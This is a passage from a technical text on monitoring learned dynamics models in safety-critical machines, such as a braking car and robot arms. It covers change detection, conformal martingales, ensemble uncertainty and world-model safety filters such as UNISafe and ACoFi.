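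Another solution is to subtract the predictable part of each error. With a correlation of 0.5, the software subtracts half the previous error. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that this reduces the problem to the case of independent errors if drift changes the average error but not the correlation. Drift is still harder to detect, because correlated errors contain less information than the same number of independent ones. In this example, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.5 of the original standard deviation, while the noise shrinks only to 0.87, so the shift is now 0.58 of the new standard deviation.

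Ignoring correlation in the noise does even more harm. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compares three detectors on computer network traffic, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1% over a million steps. The detector designed for independent noise needed a higher threshold to meet this rate, so it missed more of the small changes. Removing the correlation before testing helped, and the detector that included the correlation in its test found the most changes overall.

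### An alarm for the next stop

With h = 10, CUSUM takes about half a second to detect an error equal to the tolerance. In that time, a car at 20 m/s travels almost 10 m. Grip errors appear only under hard braking, when the brake is already at full pressure, so detecting one can only make later stops safer.

Evidence from one stop can help at the next only if the software keeps it. Suppose a driver brakes hard for 0.3 s on a road where the error is exactly at the tolerance. S rises to 6.5, which is below the limit, then falls by 0.5 per step during normal driving and reaches zero after 1.3 s. The driver could repeat this at every junction without setting off the alarm.

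The software can fix this by keeping a separate sum for hard braking and updating it only during that manoeuvre. The time between false alarms is then measured in hard braking time alone. If a full stop takes 2.5 s, a limit of 5 gives a false alarm about every 38 stops and a limit of 10 about every 5,700. But a sum carried over from last week's rain is poor evidence about today's dry road. The software can therefore keep two sums, one reset after a few hours to detect the effects of weather and one kept for months to detect wear.

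### Betting against the calibration data

CUSUM needs the standard deviation of the noise, and its false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the noise distribution. A conformal test martingale doesn't require knowing the standard deviation or the shape. It uses a method that resembles a series of bets to test whether the new errors are still exchangeable with the calibration errors.

The software ranks each new error among all the errors recorded so far, including those from the calibration data. The p-value is the share of errors that are at least as large as the new one, counting the new one itself. If the first new error after 199 calibration errors ranks second largest, its p-value is 2/200 = 0.01. If nothing has changed, small and large p-values are equally likely.

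The software starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it after each error by a factor that is large for small p-values, for example 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If all p-values are equally likely, the factor averages 1, as in a fair game, and the sequence of capital is called a martingale. By a theorem of Ville, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the software runs. Starting from 1, three p-values of 0.01 in a row bring the capital to 125 and set off an alarm at 100.

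Even in a fair game, capital usually shrinks, because the average depends on a few large wins. After 100 normal steps, it has typically fallen from 1 to a few billionths, so reaching 100 would take 15 p-values of 0.01 instead of the three needed at the start. CUSUM avoids the same problem by not letting its statistic fall below zero.

Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* applies such martingales to a simulated emergency brake. A neural network measures how unfamiliar each camera image is, and the monitor converts the results into p-values. One version calculates a martingale for each image from several reconstructions of it and adds up the values with CUSUM. Another uses only a sliding window of recent images, because consecutive images are so similar that the martingale would otherwise grow even when there is no drift. The window is a sensible compromise,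 but its p-values may not be independent or evenly distributed, so Ville's limit no longer applies.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on the quantity that the software ranks. The simulated rain changed only the camera images, not how the car braked, so an alarm indicated that the images were unfamiliar but gave no information about the accuracy of a braking model.

### Tracking whether a change is harmful

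A test martingale tests for any departure from the calibration data. Given enough data, it would set off the alarm even if the braking error rose by a steady 0.01 m/s, far below the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a useful warning should ignore such benign changes. Their method tests whether the average loss, called the risk, has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

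The loss must lie within known bounds. For the braking car, an engineer could set the loss to 1 for each full stop in which the model overestimated the deceleration by more than 1.33 m/s², and to 0 for every other stop. The risk is then the rate of these dangerous stops. The software calculates an upper limit on this rate from the calibration data. After each new stop, it calculates a lower limit on the current rate and raises an alarm if this exceeds the upper limit by more than the permitted increase.

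Monitoring a model as data arrives requires confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously. An ordinary limit holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated one repeatedly as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had failed at least once soon passed the intended 10%. They instead use limits that hold at all times. As long as the risk never rises by more than the permitted amount, these keep the chance of ever raising an alarm below a chosen value such as 5%, even if conditions keep changing. The losses must be independent, so the engineer should record one loss per whole stop instead of one per step.

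Their experiments show that it is hard to judge how harmful a change is from how it looks. They trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then blurred the images, shifted them or added zigzag lines. Shifting looks the mildest to a person, but it was the only change that consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the permitted 10 percentage points. In a separate test with photographs, only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

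The braking car would need many stops for this test. Suppose none of 1,000 calibration stops was dangerous. Under a standard bound at 97.5% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 4.3%. With a permitted increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off only when the data show that the current rate is above 9.3%. If 30% of stops are now dangerous, showing this takes more than 40 stops with an ordinary bound of this kind, and more with bounds that hold at all times. An increase of five points is also far too much to permit for an emergency brake. The method is therefore better suited to a manufacturer that collects data on stops from a whole fleet than to a single car.

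If conditions vary, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good record delays the alarm. After 1,000 safe stops, a sudden rise to 50% dangerous stops takes another 250 stops to lift the average to 10%, even with no statistical uncertainty. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but the average time to one is at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and the expected delay of its method is shorter when the loss rises more.

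The method needs the true outcome for each loss it counts. Every measurement gives an outcome to compare with the dynamics model's prediction, but accurate measurements can be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many estimated ones. A manufacturer could, for example, estimate braking errors from ordinary wheel-speed sensors in all its cars and fit precise satellite receivers to a few. Suppose 4% of all stops are dangerous according to the ordinary sensors. In 50 stops measured with both kinds of sensor, the rate is 6% according to the ordinary sensors and 10% according to the receivers. The corrected estimate is 4 + (10 − 6) = 8%. This estimate is right on average however poor the ordinary sensors are, as long as the 50 stops are representative.

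### One error, several causes

Suppose the braking car requests full pressure, the model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s², and the speed readings indicate only 6 m/s². The road may be wet, so that the model overestimates the grip. The brake pump may deliver only three quarters of the requested pressure. The speed sensor may be faulty, or someone may have altered its readings. CUSUM, a martingale and a risk test would all react to the same speed error, so they couldn't distinguish these causes.

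Separate error channels can. The software compares the requested with the measured pressure, the wheel speeds with an accelerometer, and the measured deceleration with the model's prediction for the measured pressure:

| Cause | Pressure: measured and requested | Slowdown: wheel sensors and accelerometer | Deceleration: measured and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
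| Weak brake pump | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Faulty speed sensor | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Altered speed readings | Agree | Disagree, if the accelerometer is unaffected | Disagree |

Each comparison needs its own threshold, because sensor readings also differ for harmless reasons. On a 5% downhill slope, a braking car decelerates about 0.5 m/s² less than its accelerometer indicates, because the accelerometer doesn't register the pull of gravity along the road. Wheel slip causes a temporary difference at the start of hard braking.

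If two speed sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With a third, the software can reject a single faulty source because the other two still agree. This works only if the sources don't fail together. Four wheel-speed sensors offer little protection in hard braking, because all four read too low when all four wheels slip. A satellite receiver or a camera that tracks the road surface would fail for different reasons.

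The size of a jump in a reading can also help identify the cause. If a speed reading changes by 5 m/s in 0.1 s, the implied acceleration is 50 m/s², far more than tyres can produce, so the reading must be wrong whatever the model predicts.

### Comparing several candidate models

A system can also run several models at once and check which fits the measurements. Mao and colleagues store separate vehicle models for dry, wet, snowy and icy roads, and their system can learn a new one from recent data while the car is driving. If the dry model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s², the wet model 6 and the snow model 3, a measured value of 6 points to the wet model. If no stored model fits, the cause is probably a sensor fault or something the designers did not anticipate.

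Two causes that look the same in one manoeuvre can look different in another. Under full brake pressure, the fully loaded car slows at 6.67 m/s², as would an empty car on a slightly damp road. Under gentle braking, the empty car slows at 2 m/s² on either a dry or a slightly damp road, but the loaded car slows at only 1.67 m/s². The resulting error of 0.033 m/s per step is two thirds of a standard deviation, and CUSUM with h = 10 detects it after about 5 s of gentle braking. The effect of the load can therefore be detected before any emergency.

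The comparison is only as reliable as its inputs. Mao and colleagues assume that the car's sensors identify the driving environment accurately. If the model receives the requested brake pressure instead of the measured pressure, a weak pump can look the same as a wet road, because both reduce the deceleration from 8 to 6 m/s². Mao and colleagues' uncertainty monitor estimates the combined effect of everything the current model leaves out, and the system switches to its safe controller when the estimate is large. The combined estimate is enough for that switch, but a mechanic needs the separate comparisons to know what to repair.

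### Interference with the measurements

All the checks so far allow for noise and faults in the measurements, but not for deliberate tampering. A detector based on prediction errors, also called residuals, can detect tampering only if the altered readings disagree with the model by more than the noise normally allows. Even then, the residuals can't establish that the disagreement is deliberate, because a broken sensor can produce the same errors.

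The false-alarm and detection rates in this section assume random errors, so they don't apply to deliberate interference. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a limit for radio networks whose measurements are noise-free but possibly corrupted. A monitor can keep such a system safe and avoid needless interruptions only if enough redundant or trusted channels reveal the safety-relevant quantity. Without enough of these channels, a better threshold or a more accurate model can't achieve both.

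Safe braking depends on whether the car can still stop in time, given its speed, its distance to the obstacle and the available deceleration. The design therefore needs independent evidence for each of these three quantities, but not for every part of the car's state. Two speed readings are not independent if they reach the software through the same vulnerable network.

### The detector's blind spot

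If a steady error is smaller than k standard deviations, the CUSUM sum falls on average instead of rising. With k = 0.5, the test can therefore miss errors up to 0.025 m/s per step, or 0.25 m/s² of deceleration. Noise may eventually push the sum over the limit anyway, but at h = 10 this takes 12.5 s on average for an error of exactly 0.25 m/s², far longer than a full stop takes.

Within a single stop, the check can miss larger errors, because the average detection time falls below 2.5 s only for errors above about 0.45 m/s². A car that brakes at 7.55 instead of 8 m/s² needs 26.5 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the undetected error uses up 1.5 m of the 5 m margin. An engineer should reserve this 1.5 m before allowing for anything else.

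The speed check cannot detect some sensor faults. If the speed sensor always reads 2 m/s too low, the offset cancels when the software subtracts one reading from the next, and every one-step error is zero. When the sensor reads 20 m/s, the car is travelling at 22 m/s and needs 30.25 m to stop, but the brake engages at 30 m. The speed check also cannot detect a constant offset in the distance sensor. Detecting either fault requires a comparison with another speed or distance sensor.

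Two errors can also cancel each other out and go undetected. Wheel slip can exaggerate the car's slowdown by 1.6 m/s, which is enough to cancel twelve steps of a model error at the tolerance. CUSUM normally needs fewer than six steps to detect an error of that size.

A larger k speeds up detection of large errors but widens the blind spot. Engineers often set k to half the shift they want to detect, which would be 1.33 for an error at the tolerance. A limit of 3.8 then gives about the same false-alarm rate as before, and detection takes 0.34 s instead of 0.5 s. However, the blind spot grows to 0.67 m/s². This is still half the tolerance at 20 m/s, but it exceeds the tolerance at 30 m/s, which is only 0.65 m/s². A steady error of 0.66 m/s² could therefore go unnoticed at 30 m/s, even though it would cause a collision.

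## Models that are confident and wrong

The checks described so far detect errors only after they occur. If a model could estimate its own uncertainty, the safety component could be more conservative before the machine acts. Several safety filters rely on such estimates, but a learned model can be badly wrong while its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Uncertainty from noise and from lack of data

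Suppose the braking car has made 1,000 full stops on dry asphalt, with decelerations between 7.8 and 8.2 m/s². The variation comes from gusts, bumps and sensor noise, and another 1,000 stops would not remove it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the car has never braked on gravel, the model's prediction for gravel is uncertain because it lacks data, and a few stops there would improve it. This is called epistemic uncertainty. The safety system should always allow a margin for noise, and it should treat predictions made without data cautiously until the data exist.

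The Gaussian process in Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor returns an uncertainty with each prediction. An ordinary neural network has no built-in measure of how little data it was trained on, so engineers often train several networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions, called the ensemble disagreement, is small where data are plentiful, because all the networks have to fit the same measurements, and usually larger where there are no data.

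If each network also predicts the amount of noise, the total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the networks' mean predictions. Suppose five networks predict decelerations of 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 m/s² on gravel, each with a noise variance of 0.09. The variance of the five predictions is 0.5, so lack of data accounts for most of the total of 0.59. On dry asphalt, the same networks might predict 7.9, 8, 8, 8 and 8.1. The variance of these predictions is 0.004, so almost all the uncertainty is noise.

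### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

Each network's error has a part that all the networks share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every prediction by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread. Suppose five networks learned braking on dry asphalt from speed and brake pressure. These inputs don't show whether the road is wet, so on a wet road the networks still predict a deceleration between 7.9 and 8.1 m/s². If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the error is about 2 m/s², but the networks agree as closely as they do on a dry road, and increasing their number to fifty would not change this.

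In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one world model, froze it, and then trained an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict its next latent state. The networks share the same recordings, layer design and encoder that produced the latent states, and differ only in their random starting weights. If the encoder discards a detail such as the shine of a wet road, none of the networks can use it.

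The researchers chose this design because training several full world models together is unstable and duplicating large ones takes a lot of computing resources. The instability arises because the latent states the models have to predict keep changing during training. The researchers acknowledge that the separate networks may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

Networks with different sensors, recordings or designs would share fewer mistakes, but they would cost more. Wang and colleagues warn that using a single model both to predict the future and to score it can cause common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several parts at once.

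### How optimisation selects optimistic errors

A planner can turn modest random errors into a serious bias. Suppose it compares 100 manoeuvres, all of which would really end in a collision, with a margin of −0.5 m. The model's predictions of the margin have independent errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking manoeuvre has a predicted margin of about

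−0.5 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m.

The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the highest predicted margin, and the car crashes. That margin would be about 0.27 m with only 10 candidates and about 1.12 m with 1,000, so a more thorough search makes the chosen prediction more optimistic. The model's average error on test data is still zero, because the test data doesn't over-represent the manoeuvres with the largest errors.

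Training a safety policy inside a world model repeats this selection at every step. If the model gives one dangerous state too high a value, the error spreads to all the states that lead to it, because each state's value depends on the value of the best next state.

Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that has to avoid two areas. The model's training data contained no runs that entered one of these areas. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe position. A safety policy trained on such predictions can learn that driving into the area is a good way to stay safe.

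### Biased Dreams: disagreement falls while the error grows

One remedy is to penalise predictions with high disagreement, which works only if disagreement stays high wherever the model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in recurrent state space models, the type of world model in the widely used Dreamer system. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and controlling three robots that run or hop. For each task, they trained the system five times with different random seeds and added an ensemble of five networks.

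From each training run, they selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, they let the model predict 50 steps ahead without new images. To find the true error, they replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's real position with the position a decoder read from the latent state.

The position error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement between the ensemble networks stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In those from unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards latent states that its training data cover well. For example, a rollout that starts with a robot off balance could soon show it running normally, and the networks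 would agree on that prediction even though the real robot may have fallen.

They also examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's physical state directly. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, but high disagreement among its members gave a warning. Experience with such models therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to world models.

The predicted rewards were also systematically too high when the model ran without new images. The predictions drift towards familiar states, and Berger and colleagues suggest that these are often states of successful behaviour. Overestimated rewards are particularly dangerous for a policy trained on the predictions, because they make its actions look better than they are.

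Some of the fall in disagreement may be due to the choice of starting states. If researchers pick states with the most extreme values, later values will tend to be less extreme. But this doesn't explain why the position error grew, or why disagreement didn't reveal that growth when the model started from familiar states. The decoder isn't the main cause of the error either, because decoded positions from familiar starts stayed accurate when the model received new images.

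The evidence for the attractor is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, an analysis Berger and colleagues call qualitative. They studied only one family of world models but found similar behaviour in both versions they tested. They still consider disagreement informative for a single step, so it is more useful for the next action than for the end of a long rollout.

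### UNISafe: treating high disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds disagreement to the safety margin. If l is the learned margin from known failures, u the disagreement, ε a threshold and κ a positive scale factor, the new margin is

min{l, κ(ε − u)}.

The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. The researchers then train the safety value and the safety policy as before, so the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. During operation, the filter overrides an action if the disagreement for that action exceeds ε or if the next state's safety value is too low.

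To calculate the disagreement, they use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the networks' whole predicted distributions. For two networks that predict bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance Δ apart, it is

−ln[(1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²)))/2].

The divergence is zero if the predictions coincide and approaches 0.69 as they move apart. If two networks' predictions differ by 2 m/s², the divergence is 0.67 when the predicted noise is 0.5 m/s² but only 0.12 when it is 2 m/s², because noise that large could easily explain the gap.

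Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε from familiar recordings, so it limits false alarms but not missed detections. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

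| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with noise included | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version used the spread of the predictions without separating out the noise. It failed slightly less often than the standard version but left far more runs unfinished. The world model's average error along each run was about the same with the plain filter as with no filter (60 and 59 on the researchers' scale), so the plain filter evidently did not steer the arm away from situations the model predicted badly. With UNISafe, the average error fell to 43.

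The attractor effect does limited harm to UNISafe. The safety value keeps the lowest margin along a predicted run, so one early step with high disagreement can mark the whole run as unsafe, even if disagreement falls afterwards. At runtime, the filter checks disagreement only for the next action, from a state it has just updated with a new image. UNISafe still has no protection against a rollout whose disagreement is low from the start.

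UNISafe also leaves noise out deliberately, although noise can cause failures in a system with plenty of data. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, simulated a car whose steering randomly reversed, and included such reversals in the training data. A plain filter, which averages over the possible outcomes, missed 13% of unsafe states. When random pushes disturbed the car's position instead, it missed 34%. Their filter, which trains against the worst outcome within a calibrated set of plausible ones, missed 5% and 7% respectively. On a real robot arm, it reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

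### ACoFi: checking the safety value against its own target

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) argue in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that UNISafe may be too conservative because it can keep a robot out of unfamiliar but harmless areas. Their filter, ACoFi, lets the robot enter such areas and adjusts its cutoff while running.

ACoFi checks whether the safety value keeps its promises from one step to the next. Let Q be the safety value predicted for the chosen action. After the action, the new camera image gives the next latent state, and the filter calculates the target that training taught Q to match:

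R = (1 − γ)l + γ min{l, V(next state)}.

l is the current margin and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. The target is therefore close to the lower of the current margin and the value of the next state. If Q was 0.5 and R is 0.3, the filter records an error of 0.2. If R is higher than Q, it records zero, because the prediction was conservative.

The adaptive conformal update uses these errors to set an allowance q. The filter lets the controller act only if Q is above q + γε + (1 − γ)l, where ε is now the lowest acceptable safety value. With γ close to 1, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.2, Q must exceed about 0.3. In two simulated navigation tasks, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed cutoff, especially in conditions outside the training data.

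This check counts only errors that lower the safety value, so an error in the predicted colour of the sky doesn't matter unless it changes that value. The guarantee is that, in the long run, the next state's learned value falls below the filter's predicted lower limit in at most a share α of all steps. This covers only the learned value, so if that value is wrong, the robot can be in danger while the guarantee holds. The share α also applies to all steps together. If the filter lets the controller act in only a fifth of the steps and α is 10%, up to half of the controller's actions could lead to a value below the predicted limit.

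The braking car shows how a wrong value can pass the check. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, on a road that allows braking at only 6 m/s². The model assumes 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 25 m and a learned value of 30 − 25 = 5 m. The true stopping distance is 33.3 m, so the true value is 30 − 33.3 = −3.3 m. While the car approached at constant speed, the learned value fell by 2 m per step, as predicted, so the check recorded zero error. Once full braking begins, the learned value falls to 4.5 m in the first step instead of staying at 5 m. The check detects this error, but only after a collision has become unavoidable.

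### Cao and Bansal's filter: searching for the worst nearby state

Cao and Bansal argue that UNISafe and ACoFi rely on indirect signals. Their own filter sets a radius from past latent prediction errors and acts on the lowest safety value within it.

To find the lowest safety value in the permitted region, the software starts at a point inside it and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the safety value fastest. If a move leaves the region, the software returns the point to the edge. If the safety value changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, the search can lower it by at most K times the region's radius. The filter's safety margin therefore grows and shrinks with the observed error.

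At the start of a run, the filter has no past errors to use, so it searches the largest region its cap allows. To set the cap for a simulated arm, the researchers took 100 calibration runs and found, for each run, the error that 90% of its steps did not exceed. They set the cap at 2.0, which about 95% of these run-level errors did not exceed.

The search can stop at a state where the value is low but not the lowest, so the filter may still be too optimistic. It can also reach latent states that correspond to no physically possible situation, which makes the filter too cautious. Seo and Bajcsy explain that two latent states can be close together even though the robot could not reach one of them. Their method measures distance between predicted distributions with the same formula used to train the world model, and it excludes latent states unlike those in the training data.

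When the search works, its result is easy to interpret. In one run, when the arm was about to knock over a vase, Cao and Bansal decoded the worst latent state into an image. The image showed the vase toppling, but the ordinary prediction did not.

### The slippery car, the simulated arm and the real arm

In the slippery-zone test described earlier, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of disagreement over many positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

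ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the learned value was at least as high as predicted. The test illustrates how the signals differ but doesn't give failure rates.

The timing may have helped Cao and Bansal's own filter avoid the obstacle, because the car entered the zone at step 10, when the filter had stored few errors. With the settings the researchers later used for the arm, and with the adaptive level at its target, one large error after ten small ones widens the radius to the size of the new error. After 100 small errors it takes four large ones, and after 1,000 it takes five, or a third of a second at 15 steps per second.

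The simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Its world model learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which had failed. Cao and Bansal first tested the filters with the model's natural errors. They then disturbed the model with the wrong time step (0.05 or 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s) or camera images up to four steps old.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed runs. They then replayed recorded commands under three conditions: ordinary throws, sudden forceful throws, and images that were ten steps (0.67 s) old. Each condition had 20 failed and 20 successful recordings, and the researchers tested four filters on every recording, for a total of 480 runs. A filter counted as rescuing a failed recording if it prevented the failure.

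All four filters rescued many of the ordinary throws. The table summarises the more demanding tests:

| Filter | Simulated arm, disturbed model | Real arm, forceful throws | Real arm, old images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain latent filter | Many more failures than Cao and Bansal's | Prevented few failures | At most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's |
| ACoFi | Many more failures than Cao and Bansal's | Prevented few failures | At most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's |
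| UNISafe | Fewest failures, but many unfinished tasks | Many rescues | At most half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's |
| Cao and Bansal's | Highest success rate, some unfinished tasks | Many rescues | Most rescues |

With the model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures in simulation and a success rate comparable to the others. With the disturbed model, UNISafe was the safest, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the safety policy, so the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than it did with the natural errors, partly because the arm's usual controller had not learned to resume after an intervention. Which filter is better depends on how much harm a failure would do. Stalling is a nuisance, but on a surgical robot, many interruptions might be reasonable if they prevent one injury.

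The results with old images support direct measurement, but the large error does not prove that the dynamics model is bad. The model's predictions may have been reasonable, while the images used to check them were out of date. The filter's increased caution was still appropriate, because old images do not show the current state.

The real-arm results also come from small samples. If a filter rescued 16 of 20 recordings, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its true rescue rate would run from 56% to 94%. The tests also avoided the stalling problem by replaying fixed commands, which continued whatever the filter did. A person or controller that reacts to interventions could produce different results. Cao and Bansal ran the competing filters themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

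### What the guarantee permits

The theorem behind the filter limits how often the latent error exceeds the search radius. An error can do so only if it is larger than the adaptive radius or larger than the cap. For the simulated arm, the adaptive method allows a long-run rate of 20%, plus a correction for short runs. The cap allows another 10%. Over 200 steps, the correction is

(0.8 + 0.05)/(200 × 0.05) = 0.085.

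With 95% confidence, at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.085, or 38.5%, of the errors lie outside the radius. That is up to 77 of the 200 errors, or 7.7 s at 0.1 s per step, and the theorem does not rule out all of them falling in the most dangerous part of the run. For the real arm, the researchers used looser settings and 30 calibration runs. The same calculation then gives a limit of 53.5%, with only 75% confidence.

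These are upper limits, and the actual rates may be much lower, although the adaptive method aims for 20% however good the model is.

The part of the guarantee that comes from the cap also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. A newly slippery surface breaks this assumption. If the errors on that surface are larger than the cap, the real latent state can lie outside the search region at every step. Cao and Bansal also note that the filter's own recovery actions may be missing from the calibration data. They describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

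### When the reference depends on the prediction

The filter needs a real latent state for comparison, but the encoder that supplies that state also receives the model's prediction. If an image is blurred or ambiguous, the encoder may keep the inferred state close to a wrong prediction, as the Kalman filter did in the earlier example.

The structure of the latent state can also hide errors. Dreamer, the world model that Cao and Bansal used, calculates part of the latent state from the previous state and action alone. This part is identical in the predicted and inferred states, so only the rest can reveal an error in the current step. In Seo and colleagues' model of a simulated car, the identical part made up 512 of the 544 numbers in the latent state. The other part involves random draws, so the two states differ somewhat even if the model is correct.

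The experiments show that the remaining signal can still be useful. Before relying on it, an engineer can introduce known errors, such as weaker brakes, and check whether the latent distance grows with them.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Observed error looks back at actions the machine has already taken. Disagreement looks ahead, because the software can calculate it for an action that the controller has only proposed. Each signal misses cases that the other can catch, and some cases escape both:

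| Situation | Ensemble disagreement | Observed latent error |
|---|---|---|
| The controller proposes an unfamiliar movement | Can rise before the movement | Gives no evidence until the movement begins |
| A familiar-looking surface becomes slippery | Often stays low | Rises after the first affected steps |
| The scene is unfamiliar, but the predictions are right | Can rise needlessly | Stays low |
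| The road is wet, but the car has only braked gently | Can stay low | Stays low |

A filter could intervene if either signal indicates danger. Disagreement could give a warning about a forceful throw before the arm moves, and the latent error could give one in a slippery zone after a few steps. The filter would also have the false alarms of both signals, so it would need its own calibration. On the wet road, neither signal replaces evidence from hard braking.

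## Deciding what the system does when the model fails the check

If the check shows that the dynamics model is wrong, the software should stop relying on it only when it has something better to use instead. When an automatic brake depends on the model, dropping the model can mean switching off the brake, which may leave the car with no protection. On the wet road, where the braking car slows at only 6 m/s², the wrong prediction makes the brake engage too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. With the brake switched off and a driver who doesn't react, the car hits it at 20 m/s, with ten times the energy.

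There are five main responses, and a system can combine them:

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | The error is moderate and recent data show its size | The cost rises steeply as the error grows |
| Stay where the model is accurate | The errors are confined to situations the machine can avoid | An emergency leaves no choice of situation |
| Switch to a fallback | The error is large or has no known cause | The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work |
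| Relearn the model | The change is lasting and its cause is known | New data take time to collect and may omit the important manoeuvre |
| Stop the machine | The machine is safe when it stands still | Some machines can't stop, or are in danger if they do |

### Widening the margin

The braking car's software can subtract the measured error from the predicted deceleration before it calculates the stopping distance. If recent hard braking shows that the model overestimates the deceleration by 2 m/s², the software plans for 6 m/s² and engages the brake at 33.3 + 5 = 38.3 m instead of 30 m. The brake engages at 33.6 m for an error of 1 m/s², 45 m for 3 m/s² and 55 m for 4 m/s², so each additional 1 m/s² of error adds more distance than the one before.

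This is a graded response, like Cao and Bansal's filter, which searches a larger region as the latent error grows. Small errors have little effect, and the car's behaviour doesn't change abruptly at a threshold. However, a graded response depends on a measured error, and the error measured at the last stop may differ from the error at the next.

It also needs an upper limit. If the car's sensors detect obstacles only up to 50 m away, the brake can't engage at 55 m, however accurately the error has been measured, so the car has to slow down. With a deceleration of 4 m/s² and 45 m to stop, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 45) = 19 m/s.

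### A gate based on confidence

Fisac and colleagues used an early form of the gate on a quadrotor. For each state, a Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance, the part of the acceleration that the point-mass equations don't explain. The researchers took the range that should contain the real disturbance with 95% probability, which is within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. They then calculated the safety value assuming that the disturbance always takes the worst value in this range.

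This calculation took about two seconds for the quadrotor and can take minutes for other machines, so the range and the safety value stay fixed between updates. Meanwhile, new measurements keep arriving. The software adds them to the Gaussian process and calculates λ, the current probability that the real disturbance lies inside the old range. If the range runs from d₋ to d₊, and the updated estimate has mean m and standard deviation s,

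λ = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Immediately after an update, λ is 0.95. If the mean then moves by one standard deviation and the variance stays the same, λ falls to Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96) = 0.83. It falls to 0.48 for a move of two standard deviations and 0.15 for three. The main controller acts freely while the safety value is positive and λ is above a chosen limit, λ₀. Otherwise, the software overrides it with the safe action.

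Widening the range beyond 95% makes it less likely to turn out wrong, but it also shrinks the safe region and may eliminate it. Setting the limit λ₀ close to 0.95 causes overrides after minor deviations, while setting it low lets the model become badly wrong before an override.

For the braking car, suppose the 95% range for the deceleration is 8 ± 1.33 m/s², so its lower end is the 6.67 m/s² the car needs. One standard deviation is then 0.68 m/s². With λ₀ = 0.5, the gate closes only when the best estimate falls to 6.67 m/s², which leaves no room for further error. With λ₀ = 0.8, it closes at about 7.24 m/s².

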